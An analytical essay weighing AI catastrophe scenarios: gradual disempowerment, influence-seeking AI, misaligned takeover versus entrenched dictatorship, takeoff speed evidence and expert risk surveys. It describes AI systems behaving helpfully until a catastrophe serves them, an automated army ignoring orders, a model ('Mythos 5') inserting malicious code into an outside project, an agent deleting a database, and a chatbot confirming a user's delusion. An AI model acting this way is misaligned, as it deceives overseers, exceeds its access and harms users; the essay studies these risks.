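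People would notice some of these problems and correct the measures. But as the economy grew more complex, they would need AI to design the corrections, and that AI would also be pursuing something easy to measure. Christiano, who calls this scenario "going out with a whimper", doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a while.

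The abrupt failure involves AI systems that seek influence. Training could produce such systems by accident, because helpful behaviour both earns a high score in training and helps a system gain influence. These systems would stay useful as long as that served them. Meanwhile, society would automate more and more, until it could no longer recover if many systems failed together. At that point, influence-seeking systems could gain more from a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour.

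Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would fail, putting others into conditions that were absent from their training, and the failures would spread. Survivors would then face capable systems that they could not get rid of, which does not happen after an ordinary accident. People could also lose control without bloodshed. Generals might issue an order and find that the automated army does not carry it out, and their attempts to respond could fail in the same way.

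Even if change is slow, people may not have time to respond, because dependence can build up for years before a shock reveals how far it has gone. The abrupt failure requires AI that seeks influence, though, and Christiano admitted he did not know how often training would produce such AI.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how society could collapse suddenly without any AI seeking power. In what she calls an accumulative risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with a decisive risk, the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that causes human extinction or an unrecoverable decline.

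Her example is set in 2040, when the world has several problems that each look survivable alone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fabricated videos and targeted propaganda have made it hard to know what is true, surveillance has destroyed much of the public's trust in government, and household devices have given hackers millions of ways into important networks. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

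Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable because of AI manipulation, crash. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them unwilling to trust the officials trying to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making more serious errors in the unfamiliar conditions. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

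Kasirzadeh worries about a society that stops functioning, while *Gradual Disempowerment* warns of one that might keep functioning very well without people in control of it. Better backup systems for hospitals and power grids would help against her scenario, but they would not restore people's influence over a thriving automated economy.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, so a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This is a good reason to expect a wider crisis, but it does not show that the damage would be permanent. Countries can also send help through the connections that spread a crisis, and the pandemic did not end industrial civilisation. She acknowledges that researchers still need to test the accumulative hypothesis with computer simulations and identify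 the warning signs that a society is close to collapse.

Kasirzadeh also hopes to end a quarrel between people who worry about AI's present harms and people who worry about extinction. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, told CNN that the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru's concerns were different from his and that he did not consider hers "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that the same harms can matter to both groups. Disinformation and unjust surveillance hurt people now, and they could also leave society too divided to survive a later shock. She proposes combining central oversight of the most advanced AI with a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

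This gives the two groups some projects in common. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh also uses the distinction in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* to argue that a model of how humanity might survive AI omits some of the ways it could fail to survive. But the reconciliation depends on how likely present harms are to add up to a collapse. Someone who expects society to recover from nearly any shock can still think that misaligned superintelligence deserves far more attention than present harms.

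### Whether people would notice and object

If AI systems serve their users, the users should complain when the results are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 1.5 million conversations with Claude in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper.

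The researchers looked for conversations that could lead a user to believe something false, adopt a moral judgement that was not really their own, or act against their own values. Another Claude model rated how serious each case was. The most common severe problem was a potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion about a government plot. It appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily.

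In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Some people let Claude write all their romantic messages and came back for the next one. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Companies that train AI on immediate approval could therefore unintentionally make disempowerment worse. Sharma and colleagues add that people may sincerely want to defer to AI, in which case their approval is not a mistake.

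The study provides more evidence about private life than about institutions. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which is much closer to the economic work that AI would have to take over. The researchers also measured mostly the potential for harm, because they could seldom see what users did afterwards. Still, the results give reason to doubt that users will reliably object, especially when the AI tells them what they want to hear.

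People may also notice that they are losing control and be unable to do much about it. Christiano expects many to have a vague sense that something is wrong and to support populist reforms that don't address the cause. A country that slowed down would fall behind its competitors economically and militarily. Similarly, a worker who refuses to use AI because he dislikes automation may lose his job without slowing it down.

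Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this picture treats people as far too passive. He criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group for including feedback that increases the danger but omitting feedback that would slow it, such as people interpreting what is happening to them, organising and fighting back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly to obtain rules on AI. Jedlička expects the people who lose from AI to include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers. He can imagine a lasting conflict between them and an "AI-loyalist" bloc whose incomes depend on the technology.

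He also doubts that the whole world would follow the same path. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and China's government can control how quickly companies adopt AI. Some countries might limit automation or share its benefits while others did not.

Jedlička is right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely. But resistance can fail, and he acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. If the conflict became violent, it could be the kind of shock that Kasirzadeh and Christiano fear.

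### Whether the process needs misaligned AI or selfish rulers

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes, contains the most detailed criticism of the idea. He argues that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people in power, so the idea is mostly a useful way of looking at those two dangers. He thinks it does add something to the understanding of concentrated power, because an elite could gain extreme power just by letting markets take their course.

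His objection about the economy is that people could lose their wages and still have other income. Some people will still profit from owning companies, land and AI systems. AI systems might earn wages too, but competition would push these down towards the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them little to save. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50 percent. If people kept most of the money, their spending would decide which cultural products sold, and those who avoided harmful content would do visibly better than others.

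Davidson finds it even harder to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies would lose power. There are only a few dozen of them, and if alignment worked they would have truthful, superintelligent advisers to warn them. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment is technically solved is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

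Kulveit replied that owners keep their property only as long as the state protects it. Another participant added that a worker who loses his savings can start earning again, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Kulveit also thinks Davidson treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely creates them and whoever produces most of the culture can change what rich people want. Davidson answered that people would still own the AI systems that produced that culture.

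Kulveit's example for the state was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from organisations that have collected customs since about the 13th century. Kings once had a large say in these taxes and could spend the money. The authority now collects them in the king's name, but he has almost no influence over the taxes or the spending. Company owners and presidents could similarly keep their titles while the institutions beneath them ran themselves.

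Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what could happen to them. To this commenter, the example looks more like a violent takeover in a few countries followed by surrender in the rest. The commenter granted that persuasion also mattered, since some aristocrats changed their minds after reading Voltaire and other critics. But few writers were as witty as Voltaire, while AI could make good arguments for every side, so supporters of human control might compete well even with a small share of the resources.

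Part of the disagreement is about what counts as misalignment. One of the paper's co-authors expects safe AI to perform so much worse than less safe AI that competition would stop companies from using a solution to misalignment even if they had one. Davidson still counts this as a danger from misaligned AI. The co-author also suggested that a selfish leader who wasn't trying to rule forever might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards.

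Davidson tried to construct a better version of the argument. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs, with AI systems that do not seek power but spend more than 99 percent of the value they create on aims worthless to people. Anyone who refuses to use these systems falls behind, so people adopt beliefs that make using them seem right. Hundreds of officials and executives would have to agree to stop, but they have no urgent personal reason to do so because their lives are not in danger. Each country would want its AI to inspect the others' systems before trusting a deal, but no country would allow an inspection that might reveal its secrets.

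He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely. AI that was only slightly misaligned could help fix the remaining misalignment, since developers could have millions of copies work on alignment for years during the decline. AI misaligned enough to sabotage that work would pose the ordinary danger of takeover instead.

The process does not require selfish rulers, because competition could push well-meaning ones in the same direction. It is much harder to explain how those rulers would lose power themselves if they had honest AI and could make agreements they trusted. But honest AI would help only leaders who listened to it, and one participant in the discussion noted that political leaders already regularly appoint bad advisers.

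## Which danger could arrive first

A government can watch and punish its citizens with much weaker AI than a machine would need to overpower humanity, so repression might come first. Edson Reistad makes this argument in *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He says a lasting totalitarian regime would need three technologies: surveillance of everyone, weapons that kill without a human operator, and AI that helps with internal security. He argues that all three require strictly weaker AI than human extinction through misalignment would, and that fewer things have to go wrong for totalitarianism to become permanent than for extinction.

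### The head start of repression

Much of the case that gradual concentration of power could arrive first is plausible. Chinese police were buying facial recognition in the 2010s, years before any AI agent could attack a stranger's software project. Rulers who want to stay in power already exist, whereas nobody has shown that a powerful AI will want to rule. A government can also build up repression in stages and fix what fails, but a failed takeover attempt by an AI would give people a strong reason to shut it down.

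Easier technology makes a danger possible sooner, but it doesn't determine how likely the danger is in any year after that. By the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could have destroyed each other within hours, and nobody has started such a war in the sixty years since.

The claim that fewer things have to go wrong has a similar weakness, because the number of steps matters less than how likely each one is. If a disaster requires three events, each with a 20 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, its overall chance is 0.8 percent. A disaster that requires five events, again each with an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, has an overall chance of about 33 percent.

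Comparing the number of steps each danger requires doesn't settle which could arrive first, because the steps are different. A shorter list would settle the question only if the longer list contained all of it, so that every route to a takeover also produced a permanent dictatorship along the way. A takeover requires powerful AI that has the wrong goals and a good chance of success, but it doesn't require a human ruler. A permanent dictatorship requires someone who wants to rule, officials who supply the tools, AI that obeys, and rivals who fail to interfere. A country with strong courts and careless engineers could therefore suffer a takeover without ever having a dictator, while excellent engineers working for a ruthless president could produce a permanent dictatorship without a takeover.

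Making a regime permanent may also require far more advanced AI than repression does. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* attributes the end of past totalitarian regimes to external forces, internal resistance or a drift in values over time. North Korea, founded in 1948, has so far survived all three. AI could help a ruler counter each of these threats, but the AI ability required would differ greatly between them. The levels in the last column below are rough guesses.

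| Threat to the regime | How AI could remove it | AI this would probably take |
|---|---|---|
| Organised resistance | Surveillance that finds the organisers early | Systems that police forces already buy |
| Soldiers who change sides | Autonomous weapons that obey the ruler | AI that can replace most soldiers |
| Foreign powers | An economic and military lead that nobody can match | AI far ahead of what other states have |
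| The ruler's death and drifting values | AI that goes on enforcing his wishes | AI that can govern for generations without correction |

Reistad's argument works well for organised resistance, fairly well for disloyal soldiers, and badly for the other two threats. A regime with nuclear weapons might not need a lead over foreign powers if it only wanted to rule its own country, but then the rest of the world would remain free. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the same forum, notes that no state has come close to the kind of domination that would ruin humanity's entire future.

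A dictatorship could begin long before superintelligence but still need something like superintelligence to last forever. By then, the ruler would depend on AI that might be able to seize power for itself, and Joe Rogero's warning that the owner would lose control would start to apply. Gradual disempowerment could also begin long before it becomes permanent. People may already be giving up some influence to AI, but they still have the means to get it back.

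### How the length of the gap changes the odds

Suppose that the tools for repression exist, that superintelligence will arrive T years later, and that in each year between there is a fixed chance, h, that a regime entrenches itself for good. The chance that this happens before superintelligence arrives is:

1 − (1 − h)^T

If h is 5 percent, for example, the chance is 5 percent for a one-year gap and about 40 percent for a ten-year gap. The next table adds other values, none of which is a forecast.

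| Length of the gap | 1% chance a year | 5% chance a year | 10% chance a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 3 years | 3% | 14% | 27% |
| 10 years | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 20 years | 18% | 64% | 88% |

Now suppose, again only for illustration, that superintelligence brings a 10 percent chance of misaligned takeover if no regime has entrenched itself by then. With a one-year gap and a 5 percent yearly chance of entrenchment, takeover is nearly twice as likely as entrenchment, at 9.5 percent against 5 percent. With a ten-year gap, entrenchment is almost seven times as likely as takeover, at 40 percent against 6 percent. Two people could therefore agree with everything Reistad says about technology and still disagree about which danger to put first, because one expects a faster takeoff.

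The calculation leaves out several things. A long gap would give alignment researchers more time, which should make takeover less likely. It would also give democracies more time to pass laws against abuse. An entrenched regime might ban superintelligence, but it might also race to build one and lose control of it. The yearly chance would probably not stay fixed, since the tools would keep improving.

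The length of the gap also depends on when it begins. If cameras and language models are enough for a regime to entrench itself, the gap has already begun and will last until superintelligence arrives. But it may not begin until AI is about as capable as people if a regime needs robot soldiers and AI officials, and then its length depends mostly on takeoff speed. Lifland's December 2025 forecast implied a 40 percent chance of a takeoff lasting three years or longer, which would leave considerable time for a human power grab.

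### Signs of a short gap

Recent evidence mostly points to a faster takeoff than forecasters expected. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 2,000 hours, a working year, in a little under two years.

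AI's ability to complete longer tasks matters here mainly if it speeds up AI research. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to make the same training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those using Opus 4.6. Random assignment makes this better evidence than asking engineers how much faster they feel, but the trial was small and covered a single task whose result is easy to measure.

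METR has also examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's progress has roughly doubled in speed, as Lifland and colleagues noted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return seems to prevent further acceleration. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the feedback behind an intelligence explosion. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away.

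Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

This assessment was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which puts it five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They then used several methods to predict when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the world's best human researchers,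 working without AI.

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Runs of their model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Several of these methods use data from the same company over the same few months, so they are not independent. Lifland and his co-authors warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main conclusion. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also mention a simple model by Tom Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep accelerating its own progress through better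 software, without many more chips. A ruler who needed AI of roughly human ability to entrench himself would then have very little time to do so before superintelligence arrived.

The automation levels come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic used a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from level 0, where AI isn't involved, to level 5, where AI works entirely by itself. At level 4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Over 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI, but none of it had reached level 5.

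According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic produced these figures by taking about 15,000 tasks from July's work logs, internal messages and other documents and sorting them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic could easily have got the levels wrong, because it used its own product to grade that product. The rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months is harder to attribute to grading error, unless the grading became more lenient over that period.

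### Signs of a longer gap

Sceptics have questioned what the time horizon measures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to see how well the time people need for a task predicts its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. A model therefore needed much less improvement to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in time horizons may have been easier to achieve than it looked.

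The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, including tasks that some or all of the people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves a predicted date by only about four months.

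Data on real work may be a bigger problem for the trend. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The estimated length of tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If internal horizons grew as fast as METR's, AI's performance on real work would be about a year and a half behind its performance on benchmarks. Naam argues that they are growing much more slowly, at least at OpenAI between June and October, in which case the lag would keep increasing. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, but his data come from the kind of work that an intelligence explosion would have to speed up.

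Messy work often has no quick test of success. AI companies improve their models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and so works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, but all three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where results are easy to check, so other abilities may not have sped up as much. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests of judgement from METR's November update. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

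Open-ended research needs judgement, and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his colleagues found that AI agents doing it fell short in both judgement and creativity, though he accepts that this could change in the near future. Until it does, an AI that writes nearly all of a laboratory's code might still depend on people for its best ideas.

The AI Futures Project's past revisions are a reason to treat the early dates cautiously. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) changed little and expressed somewhat more confidence, and then the November update moved the dates much earlier. All of these changes were towards earlier dates, which suggests the forecasters had been too conservative. But if one heavily redacted assessment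 can shift a forecast this far, the forecast could also shift back.

A short gap now seems more likely than it did a year ago, and anyone planning for these dangers should seriously consider that it may last less than three years. The evidence is much weaker on whether AI can supply the judgement and original ideas that an intelligence explosion would need.

### AI as normal technology

Other sceptics accept that AI will become very capable but doubt that this will quickly give it power. Narayanan and another computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a separate species. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal"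 does not mean mundane or predictable.

Their main reason is that inventing a technology takes much less time than putting it to use. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned whole factories and retrained their workers. A hospital that buys a better AI system also has to test it, change its procedures, train its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes. The more dangerous an error would be, the longer this takes. Better AI can't remove all of these delays, because some come from waiting for real-world experience or for people to agree.

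Slow adoption also makes a sudden takeover look unlikely. Organisations normally give a system important work only after it has done less important work well, so systems that misunderstand their instructions should fail while the damage is small. People can also restrict a system's access and monitor it with other software. Even a brilliant AI that controlled no money, machinery or legal authority would have to get them from people who have reasons to refuse.

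Social harms do not depend on such a breakthrough. Employers can already use AI to pressure workers, governments can use it for surveillance, and companies can use it to influence what people read. If AI spreads over decades, these problems will affect billions of people long before superintelligence could threaten anyone, so Narayanan and Kapoor think these harms should get attention first. They rank the dangers in much the same order as Reistad, but without relying on his claim that totalitarianism could become permanent.

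Narayanan (2026) later qualified the framework in *What will be left for us to work on?*, telling a machine-learning conference in July that it is correct unless and until some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement. He said people should take this possibility seriously, but that no achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan replied to Anthropic's 26 percent figure in a September 2026 note. He sees a long series of steps between delegating tasks to AI and an intelligence explosion. A company can delegate a task without fully automating it, automate tasks without automating the process they belong to, and automate a process without making faster progress. Faster progress need not lead to recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement need not lead to an explosion.

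He cites programming as a precedent. Many companies now have AI write practically all their code, but they still need engineers. They release software somewhat faster, and it is unclear whether users are much better off. He expects the same in AI research, with AI doing whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He also points out that science as a whole has slowed by most measures even as individual scientists have become more productive. AI could make this worse if every researcher uses similar models and gets similar ideas.

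METR's November assessment came out after this note and counts against part of it. If Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and AI causes most of that acceleration, then automation has already sped up progress at one company. It hasn't yet led to AI that can improve itself without people, and Narayanan may be right that the last part of the work will be the hardest to automate.

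He welcomes the need for people because it gives them regular chances to check what AI is doing. He thinks full recursive self-improvement could end this, and that governments would do better to regulate it than to limit computing power or try to define superintelligence. But people may lose effective oversight well before they leave the process altogether. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 conversation records a week and passes roughly the 50 most urgent to human reviewers. People still make the final decision on those cases, but the company relies on AI to choose them.

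Slow adoption also protects people less from an AI that can act against organizations that haven't adopted it. In the July 2026 incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainers had never agreed to use it. An AI that hacked companies or deceived their staff could gain access to money and machinery without earning anyone's trust. The argument from slow diffusion remains most convincing for physical obstacles, such as building factories, which the AI would still face.

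The same argument should make people less worried about some of the gradual dangers. If employers take decades to replace workers, rulers will still need their citizens' labour and taxes during that time, and citizens will keep much of their economic leverage. The Chinese purchases of facial recognition suggest that police forces can adopt a narrow tool much faster than an economy can reorganise. *AI as Normal Technology* therefore gives more reason to deal with surveillance first than to expect governments to stop needing their citizens soon.

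### Why a fast takeoff could also help a plotter

A short gap leaves less time for a human power grab, but it could also make an attempt far more tempting and more likely to succeed, so the worked example does not show that a short gap makes power grabs unlikely. If a fast takeoff raised the yearly chance of a power grab from 5 to 40 percent, one year would carry about the same risk as ten ordinary years.

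*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims that people often run together: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will then rapidly transform the world. Someone plotting to seize power could benefit most if the first two were true and the third were false. A few people would then have superhuman advice on strategy, hacking and persuasion while everyone else still relied on institutions from an earlier time. Slow adoption of AI is therefore a danger as well as a safeguard, because it can keep the best AI in a few hands.

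Speed also magnifies any lead, so being six months ahead of rivals could be decisive. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* describes how a movement with a large technological lead could impose its values on everyone else. It also observes that a race for advanced AI makes international competition more all-or-nothing, or at least makes it seem that way. A leader who expects the winner to take everything has a reason to act before his rivals, even if he would have preferred the status quo.

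The usual checks would still be slow. The Geneva talks gave countries two years just to suggest rules for autonomous weapons, and the courts had not resolved Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon eight months after it began. A takeoff of less than a year could be over before either process was complete. Secrecy would make this worse, because legislators can't respond to a breakthrough they haven't heard about, and even METR could not publish most of the evidence behind its assessment.

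A fast takeoff would leave a plotter little time to build factories or get his systems into the armed forces, so it favours people who already have authority over an army or can hack into one. A plotter might also lose his lead through theft. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained AI able to replace its best researchers in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. That would prevent an American monopoly, but it would also give the same AI to a government that already censors its press.

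A person using AI to seize power would have very little time to check whether it was really loyal to him, so a reckless plotter could end up handing power to a misaligned AI.

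## What surveys and forecasts say about the odds

In a recent MIT study, experts considered misaligned AI and concentrated power about equally likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. This is weak evidence about takeover and dictatorship, because the study's definitions of both risks, and of catastrophe, were very broad. Other surveys don't show which danger is more likely either, because they cover different periods for the two dangers or use a much higher threshold for one than for the other.

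### The MIT study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds, from September to November 2025. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed some expertise in it. 125 did so for AI pursuing its own goals, and 80 for what the study calls power centralization.

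In the question, which MIT FutureTech reproduces, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each was "over the next 5 years (2025-2030)". They did this once assuming that nobody would take further measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and organisations would make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The researchers kept that phrase vague on purpose, so experts may have had quite different policies in mind.

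On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if no further measures are taken. The table shows some of the highest figures. The 17 percent for AI pursuing its own goals is calculated from the 8-point fall, to 9 percent, that Saeri and colleagues report.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no further measures | With practical measures |
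|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Power centralization is rated about one percentage point higher than AI pursuing its own goals, or two points higher with practical measures. Neither gap means much, because the 95 percent confidence interval for power centralization alone runs from 12.1 to 24.8 percent, and some people rated only one of the two risks.

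MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for general readers, quotes an expert who called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk". The expert reasoned that the companies developing AI are also best placed to benefit from it, and that technical safeguards can't easily change this. But the average estimates hardly suggest that power centralization is more persistent than misalignment. Practical measures lowered the estimate for power centralization by about 7 points and the one for AI pursuing its own goals by 8.

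### How little counted as a catastrophe

A risk counted as catastrophic if it could cause more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, or an outcome such as "global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in" or a total surveillance state. Experts were supposed to rate a risk that involved several kinds of harm by whichever was worst on the scale, so financial losses alone could be enough.

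Some of the experts noticed how low this threshold was. One calculated that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would count as catastrophic, even in a future where humanity was flourishing. Another treated the threshold as $20 billion a year, presumably by spreading $100 billion over five years, and concluded that AI-assisted financial scams had already passed it.

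The same scale puts "breakdown of democratic institutions and authoritarian takeover" one level lower, under severe harm. A coup in a single democracy could therefore rank below heavy financial losses among programmers, unless it also cost $100 billion or became permanent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm. They suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

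The risks were just as broad. The definition of power centralization includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, which is far milder than the extreme concentration that Stead and Hobbs describe. One expert based a rating on the fact that the ten largest companies had come to make up 38 percent of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Another was thinking of AI start-ups that might have to sell themselves cheaply to bigger competitors.

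AI pursuing its own goals could likewise mean something much less serious than a takeover. One expert cited a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while carrying out a legitimate task. The 17 and 18 percent figures therefore combine ordinary accidents and market dominance with the outcomes that MIRI and Forethought fear, in unknown proportions.

The 24 categories also overlap, so adding up those that concern each danger would count some scenarios twice. Harm from misaligned AI, for example, can count under both dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals. Government surveillance falls under a category about disinformation and influence, while people handing key decisions to AI is a separate category. We also can't work out the chance that at least one catastrophe happens. It would be about 85 percent for 18 independent risks of 10 percent each, but Saeri and colleagues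 warn against this kind of conclusion because the catastrophes probably share causes.

Another question in the study avoids one of these problems because every expert considered all 24 risks, choosing up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts, and power centralization came second, at 23.5 percent. AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) was not in the top five. This suggests that more of these experts worried about power centralization than about misalignment, at least in the short term. But someone who expected a takeover in 2035 would have had no reason to choose misalignment, and some who chose power centralization may have been mainly worried about inequality.

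Of the 826 invitations that Saeri and colleagues could track, only 163 led to a completed survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more worried than the average expert, which could make all the estimates too high. The last round also ended before the events of 2026, including the July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked outsiders, so the answers may be out of date.

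### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey that ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and members of the public. This time it asked about an AI catastrophe, defined as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. At today's population, that means over 800 million deaths.

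Forecasters gave separate answers for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median expert's forecasts.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the figure for 2030 is far below the 17 and 18 percent in the MIT study. Much of the difference probably comes from the threshold, which is about 800 times the MIT study's when measured in deaths. Saeri and colleagues make the same point about earlier forecasting tournaments, where forecasters gave estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 percent for 2030 with a threshold of 800 million deaths.

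The institute's panel gave much higher odds when asked about a lower threshold, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the chance at 62 percent, the median superforecaster at 70 percent, and the public at 35 percent. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure.

The panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, would classify as authoritarian. At present only China and Russia are classified that way. The other eight are the United States, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India, France, Italy and Canada. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly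 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight would join China and Russia, and a 5 percent chance that at least three would.

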